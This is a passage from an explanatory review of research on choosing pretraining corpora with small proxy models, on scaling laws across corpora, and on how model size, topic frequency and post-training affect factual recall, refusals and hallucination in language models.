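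The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues tested whether results from small models predicted which corpus would give higher average accuracy at 1 billion parameters, measured on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over three runs. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80 percent of pairs, using about 2 percent of the computation of a full-size run. That is about 240 correct predictions, compared with 150 expected by chance. A mistake between two nearly equal corpora counts the same as one between the best and the worst, so the score doesn't show how much accuracy the wrong choices would lose.

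The benchmarks differed widely in how easy they were to predict:

| Benchmark | What small runs could predict |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | The better corpus, with up to 100,000 times less computation than the target |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | The better corpus, with much less computation than HellaSwag needed |
| HellaSwag | Little below a certain amount of computation, then steadily more |
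| SocialIQA (social situations) | Unreliable at every size |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Almost nothing; only unfinished runs of the target model itself helped |
| Two sets of mathematics problems | Almost nothing |

Small training runs can show which of two corpora is better only if the difference in results is larger than the noise between runs that differ only in their random seed. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. A 1-point difference based on a single run per corpus would therefore be weak evidence that one corpus is better.

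Accuracy records only whether the right answer has the highest probability, which may almost never happen when a small model attempts a hard task. Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked the small models by the average probability they gave to the right answer. On two collections of programming tasks, this raised the share of correct predictions about the large models' accuracy from about chance to about 80 percent, but it did not help with mathematics.

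### When the learning rate decides the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size, including the target size. Wang and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong thing, because developers adapt the settings of a large run to its corpus. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights, affected their own rankings more than any other setting.

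Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a large corpus of filtered web pages, with a version that removed repetitive pages more strictly. DCLM rejects a page if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15 percent of its characters. The stricter version lowers this limit to 8 percent and lowers the limits for longer sequences similarly. They trained models of 125 million parameters on both corpora at two similar learning rates, both close to the best values. The original DCLM had the lower loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher one. They suspect that the more repetitive corpus works better with smaller updates to the model's weights.

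The problem also occurred with a model of 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on six mixtures of web text that an automatic filter had scored for similarity to Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70 percent higher-scoring text looked best. But when the researchers used the best learning rate for each mixture, the 70 percent mixture had a loss more than 0.05 higher than the 50 percent mixture.

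Wang and colleagues explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training text, which is the list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each parameter, and let h be the gradient of the loss on the test text. The step changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a slope and a correction for its bending, then gives

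change in test loss ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b

where a = h · g and b = gᵀHg. The number a measures how well the training step agrees with the step that would most help on the test text. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss, so b measures how quickly the slope changes along the step. If b is positive, a long step can overshoot. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but divides the second by four, so at very small rates only a matters.

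Suppose corpus A has a = 1 and b = 10, while corpus B has a = 0.8 and b = 4 (invented values).

| Learning rate | Fall in test loss with A | Fall in test loss with B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0078 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.060 | B |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.080 | B |

Corpus A agrees better with the test text, but its benefit disappears sooner as the steps get longer. Its largest possible fall is 0.050, at a rate of 0.1, while B's is 0.080, at a rate of 0.2.

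### The same settings or the best settings

An experiment that changes the corpus and keeps "everything else fixed" can use the same training settings for both corpora or the best settings for each. In the invented example, corpus A ranks higher with a learning rate of 0.01 for both, but corpus B ranks higher with the best rate for each.

Both comparisons are reasonable. Using the same settings shows the effect of changing only the corpus, while using the best settings for each corpus shows what a developer could achieve with it, which is what Wang and colleagues think a ranking should measure. In that case, a different learning rate is part of the effect of changing the corpus, since the developer chose it for the new text.

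If researchers use the same settings for both corpora, a model trained on forum posts might state more false facts only because the learning rate suited the other corpus better. If they tune the settings for each corpus, they have to decide what to tune for. Developers often tune for the lowest loss, but those settings may not produce the fewest false claims. Dang and colleagues, for example, found that the damage from new facts depended heavily on the number of updates to the model.

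The choice of training settings probably matters less when the change to the corpus is small. Hubble's insertions made up at most 0.08 percent of the training text, so the best settings for the standard and perturbed models should be almost the same. Deleting 30 percent of a corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did, could change the best settings noticeably. A researcher could check by repeating the comparison at several learning rates and seeing whether the same corpus gives better results each time.

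### Training the proxy at a very small learning rate

Finding the best settings for every corpus takes a lot of compute. For the large models, Wang and colleagues searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes (the amount of text per update) and three strengths of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. A full search takes 72 runs per corpus. To use less compute, they propose training only the proxy, with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

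They tested this on 23 corpora: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, three published web corpora, the six mixtures by quality score and four stricter versions of DCLM. They compared each proxy's ranking with the tuned large model's using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With standard learning rates, the rankings from three proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned model of 774 million parameters. With learning rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlations rose above 0.92.

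The paper reports a correlation above 0.95 for a proxy of 125 million parameters and a tuned model of 1 billion. Its introduction gives the learning rate for this result as 10⁻⁵, but the caption of the figure it cites gives 10⁻⁶. Both rates are within the recommended range, so the discrepancy hardly affects the advice.

If a team tuned the large model separately on each of the few corpora that a standard proxy ranked highest, its lowest loss could still be more than 0.25 above that of the best corpus. Training the proxy with very small learning rates largely avoided this problem and made the rankings less sensitive to random seeds. The order of the corpora emerged after about 3,000 of 11,000 training steps.

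The Taylor expansion explains why rankings are stable at very small learning rates, but it does not show that the corpus ranked first at those rates will also rank first after tuning. In the invented example, A ranks first at the smallest rate, but B is better when both are tuned. The largest possible fall in loss from one step is a²/(2b), which depends on b as well as a. The evidence for the remedy therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

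Wang and colleagues tested the proposed explanation directly by summing the agreement term a over the first 2,000 training steps of a small and a large model. At small learning rates, the two models' sums had a correlation above 0.98. The small model's sums had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned large model's ranking, even at higher learning rates, where the small model's loss predicted that ranking poorly. Agreement between the training and test text seems to account for much of a corpus's eventual rank, at least for these 23 corpora.

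Wang and colleagues also proved a related result for random feature models, which are simple networks that train only their last layer. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two corpora will very likely rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide network. But the proof assumes that the model trains long enough to get close to its final state. A language model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for the usual number of steps is still far from that state, and Wang and colleagues call such rates impractical for complete training.

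The remedy also held up under different batch sizes, weight decays and lengths of training. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with up to 160 tokens per parameter, although this test used only 14 corpora and a target model of 410 million parameters. All the models trained for a single epoch, and how to design a proxy for repeated data remains an open question.

### How two scaling curves can cross

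Even with suitable settings, one corpus can be better for a short training run and another for a long one. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 corpora from the same web crawl by filtering pages, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' to each corpus separately. All the constants, including the exponents, changed with the corpus.

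Two of the fits by Ardalani and colleagues illustrate this. They filtered one corpus lightly, using only a measure of how hard the text is to predict. For the heavily filtered corpus, they also removed offensive and garbled pages and kept only pages with a high PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. The table shows the loss calculated from their published constants for a model large enough that the model-size term is negligible.

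| Training tokens (D) | Lightly filtered: 0.35 + 1537/D^0.23 | Heavily filtered: 0.36 + 210/D^0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 8.05 | 5.63 |
| 100 billion | 4.89 | 4.01 |
| 1 trillion | 3.02 | 2.88 |
| 10 trillion | 1.92 | 2.11 |

A developer who compared the two corpora at 100 billion tokens would choose the heavily filtered one, because its loss would be much lower. At 10 trillion tokens, the lightly filtered corpus would have a loss 0.18 lower. Its larger coefficient, 1537, makes its loss higher at first, but its larger exponent makes the loss fall faster as tokens increase.

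The crossing point is very uncertain. With these constants it lies at about 2 trillion tokens, ten times the length of the longest run. Changing the exponent 0.23 by 0.005, which is within rounding, moves it to about 0.3 trillion or 18 trillion tokens, depending on the direction of the change. The fitted values of E, the loss of an ideal predictor, also look too low. They range from 0.05 to 0.50 for the five corpora in this comparison, compared with 1.69 in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Differences in the test text could explain part of this gap, but a lower E may also have been offset by smaller exponents in the fits. The example illustrates how curves can cross, but it is a less reliable guide to which corpus to use for a frontier-scale run.

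Ardalani and colleagues observed that scaling curves for different corpora often crossed, and they recommend ranking corpora by fitted curves instead of by small runs alone. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to several small models, and none picked the better corpus more efficiently than ranking corpora at a single model size. The curves they observed also crossed often, and they could not easily separate real crossings from noise, but they conclude that crossings rarely made the single-size ranking wrong up to 1 billion parameters. Over a longer extrapolation, both a crossing and a large error in the fitted curve become more likely.

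The fits also imply that the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter depends on the corpus. At the compute budget used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated optimal ratio differed between corpora by a factor of up to 182. If this estimate is even roughly right, training every model on 20 tokens per parameter is another fixed setting that can favour one corpus over another.

### From rankings to false claims

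These studies measured loss or accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where a model cannot decline to answer, and none of them counted false claims. Small runs predicted results well on MMLU and ARC-Easy, which require some knowledge. Rankings by knowledge of rare facts are less certain, because a small model may be too small to learn those facts.

The corpus that gives the lowest loss on general text is also not necessarily the best one for factual questions. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one set of texts and its loss on another depends mainly on the pretraining data and little on model size. Two corpora that give the same loss on web pages could therefore give different losses on factual questions, and a small proxy might reveal the difference if tested directly on such questions.

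Removing duplicates could affect loss and factual recall differently. According to the fits of Ardalani and colleagues, removing exact duplicates kept 83 percent of the text and let a model reach the same loss with about a hundredth of the computation. But removing copies can also reduce how often each fact is repeated, so a deduplicated corpus could yield lower loss and still lead to more false answers about rare subjects. Ardalani and colleagues did not test this.

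The probability of the right answer worked well as a measure for small models, but it can mislead because it ignores the wrong answers. Suppose a model trained on corpus A gives the right birthplace a probability of 4 percent and a wrong one 6 percent, while a model trained on corpus B gives them 3 and 1 percent. Corpus A ranks higher on this measure, even though its model gives the wrong birthplace a higher probability than the right one. Magnusson and colleagues also tried measures that penalise probability on wrong answers. On several benchmarks, these predicted less well than the probability of the right answer when the proxy model was small, and matched it only as the proxy approached the size of the target model.

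A proxy model trained at a very small learning rate ranks corpora mostly by how closely they resemble the test text. It also changes so little during training that it probably learns few individual facts. Even if its loss ranked the corpora correctly, its false answers would then be weak evidence about how a fully trained model would answer.

The target models are also small. The largest runs by Magnusson and colleagues used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, and Chinchilla's 2022 training run used more than 800 times as many.

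Magnusson and colleagues released all of their models, so much of the work at smaller scales is already done. Researchers could ask each model factual questions, count the false answers and check whether the small models rank the corpora in the same order as the large ones. One corpus is a copy of another without its Reddit posts, so they could also test whether removing forum text changes the number of false answers. The result would apply only to models of up to 1 billion parameters with identical settings.

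## Inferring the effects of size and data from finished models

Nobody outside the companies that build the largest language models can retrain them on an altered corpus, but researchers can ask many released models the same questions and look for patterns in the answers. These observational studies cover far larger models than the experiments do, including some with more than a trillion parameters. Their weakness is that each developer chose the training data, usually without publishing it, and developers of closed models do not disclose parameter counts either. Most of the analysis therefore uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

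### A formula for model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references. A program called SourceVerify searched for each reference in catalogues such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar, then compared the reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the records it found.

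A matching detail counts as +1, a contradicted one as −1 and an unconfirmed one as 0, with some credit for partial matches. Suppose a reference has the right title and authors, the wrong year, a journal the program cannot confirm, and no identifier. With the published weights, it scores 0.40. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic and called the result recall quality. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other authors checked it against human judgments. In 301 ratings, the program never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones.

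The researchers fitted a formula to the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. These models have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from four families (Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen).

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives the curve its S shape. Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with the idea that a model stores many facts in overlapping form, so each fact has to stand out from the interference of the others. On this account, more mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. They do not claim to derive the formula from this idea.

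The table shows the quality that the formula predicts for three model sizes and three of the topics.

| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Voter turnout (10,283) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Model size and topic frequency together explain 60 percent of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.60). Size alone explains 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

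Making a topic ten times rarer lowers the sum in brackets by 0.46. To compensate, log₁₀ P must rise by 0.46/1.48, or 0.31, so the model must be larger by a factor of 10^0.31, or about 2. A model with 140 billion parameters should therefore do about as well on a topic with 1,000 papers as a model with 70 billion does on a topic with 10,000. When the researchers scored only whether the title belonged to a real paper, the new coefficients gave a factor of 1.8.

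DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the quintillion parameters that Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated for their own questions in 2022. The two estimates are uncertain because even the lower one is about 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

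### Counting papers instead of mentions

The factor of 2 seems surprisingly small compared with the result of Gu and colleagues, whose measured exponent implies that a fact ten times rarer requires a model about seven times larger. Part of the explanation must be that Gu and colleagues counted how often the training text stated each fact, whereas S counts papers on a topic. A new paper about voter turnout mostly adds new facts and cites only a few of the older papers. The two results would agree if ten times as many papers on a topic meant only about 2.3 times as many mentions of each paper a model might cite. The small coefficient of S is therefore not evidence that repeating a fact has little effect.

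The count can also include works that aren't about the topic. OpenAlex returns 8.6 million works for "energy" and 0.8 million for "economics", probably in part because physicists and chemists use the word "energy" in their abstracts. OpenAlex also doesn't count the lecture notes, reading lists and news articles that mention a paper. Smith and colleagues had no access to any of the training corpora.

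Apart from any effect of training data, narrow topics are also harder because the model has fewer papers to choose from. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can pick the ones it has learned best from more than a million. For rural school dropout, ten papers are almost a third of all those OpenAlex lists on the topic. This difference could account for some of the apparent effect of frequency.

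A separate test within topics avoids part of the problem. If models learn the most frequently mentioned papers first, small models should recall mainly famous ones. The references that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median fell fairly steadily as model size increased. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding on document counts, but it has the same confounders, and citations are again a proxy for how often a paper is mentioned.

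### Comparing models within one family

Models of the same size can score very differently. In the reference test, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters, scored 0.14. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token.

Comparing models from one developer should remove some of these differences, because members of a family often share training data and methods. Smith and colleagues report that R² rises to between 0.74 and 0.94 within families. But these figures seem to describe each model's average score, which size alone predicts with an R² of 0.79 across all 16 dense models. Two of the four families also contribute only three models each, and a line fitted to three random points has an average R² of 0.5.

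The families also mix generations. The Gemma group combines three Gemma 3 models with one Gemma 4 model, and the Llama group covers versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.61 and 0.45. Within the Llama family, scores rise by about 0.22 with a tenfold increase in size, so this gap is about as large as the one associated with a fivefold difference in size. Later training alone can also change a model's score. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.64 in its base version and 0.70 after another developer fine-tuned it.

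Even models from one generation may be trained on different numbers of tokens. If the larger model was also trained on more text, its advantage combines the effects of size and data. Training both on the same text gives the larger one fewer tokens per parameter. The BLOOM models that Kandpal and colleagues tested shared one corpus, so they are better for measuring the effect of size, but few developers of recent models publish enough information to repeat that comparison.

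### Estimating a model's size from what it can answer

Storing a fact takes capacity, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall should roughly indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this idea to estimate the parameter counts of closed models. Until then, outsiders had inferred these counts mainly from a model's speed and price.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, whose answers a model could hardly work out by reasoning. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, while a hard one asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa in Russia's Arkhangelsk region flows into. Li used six models of increasing capability to set the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The hardest tier contains questions that all six models failed.

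After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

N is the number of parameters in billions, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.91. Li uses the fitted line to estimate an unknown size from a model's accuracy. A model with an accuracy of 69.4 percent would have about 700 billion parameters, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 220 billion to 2.2 trillion, a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

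Li's method of choosing questions may have tightened the fit, because it kept questions that larger models answered and smaller ones did not. However, Li did not use most of the 93 models to choose the questions. A similar fit on SimpleQA, whose questions Li did not choose, gave an R² of 0.90, although only ten models had published scores.

Li is the paper's only author, and its first version contained serious errors. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the analysis in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a LessWrong post, and found that the code did not score answers as Li had described. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that got 10 of 200 hard questions right, answered 150 wrongly and declined the other 40 would average −0.7. Li wrote that such scores remained negative, but the code raised them to zero. This flattened the line relating accuracy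 to model size, so a few extra points of accuracy implied an enormous increase in size.

Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They warn against trusting the new figure as well, and take the change as a sign of how much the estimates depend on the method. In a reply below the post, Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The revised version does not penalize wrong answers, so the disputed rule no longer matters, and it puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

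### Little gain over time at a fixed size

Li's comparison of older and newer models is more useful for research on training data. Li fitted accuracy to size and release date for 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not statistically significant. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the corresponding result in the first version by adjusting for developer and model family, among other changes, and it held each time.

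This result contradicts a prediction based on the "densing law", a trend measured on general benchmarks in which the model size needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If that trend held for obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

Whatever developers did to improve their corpora in this period evidently did not produce gains of that kind in the recall of obscure facts. But the confidence interval allows for a smaller improvement of up to 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from having about 84 percent more parameters. That would be a substantial benefit from better data or training.

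Release date is also a poor measure of data quality. Developers may have improved their corpora for programming and mathematics while removing pages with obscure facts. An average over 100 models would also hide one developer's success with factual text. The trend therefore cannot show how much a model would learn if its developer added or repeated the relevant documents. Researchers who did this, such as Gu and colleagues, found large effects at a fixed model size.

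The results on Li's own questions suggest that the data matters. For 78 questions about entities with an English Wikipedia article, the number of page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The kind of fact also mattered. The table groups entities by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them and shows how often models answered correctly.

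| Language editions | Questions about a name | Questions about a founding or opening year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Texts that mention a famous bridge give its name but seldom the year it opened. Li suggests that for a model to learn a fact, that fact must itself be mentioned often enough, however famous its subject. The comparison is only suggestive because the groups contain different entities and questions, but it is consistent with the Hubble experiments, in which models learned some details of a biography and not others.

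### Practice with the test

Recall of obscure facts hardly changed, but in a similar fit to 30 models, MMLU scores at a fixed model size rose by 0.58 points a month. Someone using MMLU to measure knowledge would conclude that models learn many more facts from newer corpora.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) offer another explanation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. From late 2023, developers increasingly added question-and-answer material to their pretraining data or used benchmark results to choose that data. This is legitimate, since it need not involve the test questions, but it gives some models more practice with the form of the test.

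One study compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The older models gained far more from this practice, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

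Two further tests support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their MMLU scores by 8.6 points, similar to the newer models' lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but much better when the prompt listed the options and asked for a choice. Both formats required the same facts, so knowledge of those facts can't explain the difference.

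Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them, which takes much less compute than pretraining them again on the same corpus. In research on hallucination, though, the same practice could cause more errors in some models than in others. Dang and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts causes errors on familiar ones, and a practice question may be familiar to a large model but new to a small one. Practice with questions that always have an answer could also remove a model's tendency to decline to answer.

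### Refusals that look like missing knowledge

A model that declines to answer a question may still have learned the fact. Li's revised scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer, which makes models that often refuse look small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered only 51.1 percent correctly. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15 percent of the questions and the newer one declined 85 percent. Attributing the difference in accuracy to size would suggest that the newer model has about 22 times fewer parameters.

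Deducting points for wrong answers instead favours models that often decline to answer. Raising the penalty from 0 to 2 points for the same answers increased the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines, from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. It lowered the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely declines, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

A refusal does not show whether the model could have answered, but a researcher can ask again and instruct it to guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, its share of correct answers rose, so it had probably learned some of the facts it had declined to give. Test settings also affect scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points on Li's questions when it reasoned before answering, as much as the formula predicts for a model more than ten times larger.

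### Knowing more and making fewer false claims

The share of questions a model answers falsely depends on how many answers it lacks and how often it answers anyway. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than another and also hallucinate more, as o4-mini did compared with GPT-5-mini.

Released models differ widely in how often they guess. Li measured this as the share of false answers, rather than refusals, among the questions in the three hardest tiers that a model failed to answer correctly.

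| Models | False answers among the questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Claude models | 11% on average |
| Small GPT-5 models (mini and nano) | 3–4% |

OpenAI's models appear at both ends of the range. Such a large change between generations probably comes from training done after pretraining rather than from the pretraining corpus.

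The reference test hides this difference because its prompt asked for exactly ten references and no commentary. Models almost never declined, so those that recalled more real references invented fewer. Of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 42 percent had no confirmed source, compared with 13 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model. These figures approximate the rate of hallucination when a model has to answer, but they do not show how often the same models would invent references if they could stop after the ones they had learned.

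In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested what models do when no correct answer exists. They wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests contradicted a mathematical proof, while others asked for a software package that does not exist. The researchers define hallucination as code or claims that rely on something that doesn't exist or cannot be true, even if the model warns the user before writing the code.

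Models hallucinated on 54 percent of these requests and refused 31 percent. Only one of 1,547 responses to similar but solvable requests was a mistaken refusal, so the models were not cautious in general. The benefit of size depended on the type of request. For impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, the hallucination rate fell from 84 percent in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32 percent in those with at least 80 billion. For packages and features that do not exist, it fell only from 88 to 61 percent. The largest model invented details on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

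A larger model can use more of what it has learned about mathematics to reject an impossible algorithm. To reject a fictional package, a model has to determine that no package has the unfamiliar name, and learning about more real packages doesn't directly teach that. The name may also resemble many real ones. Models detected 86 percent of misspelled package names but invented details for 94 percent of fictional names that were spelled normally.

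Two gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, had the same overall hallucination rate. The models belong to the same family, but the comparison covers only these two and one unusual kind of question, so it doesn't rule out a benefit of size elsewhere. Dasu and colleagues also found that presenting a request as routine work instead of as a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. Differences between requests explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15 percent.
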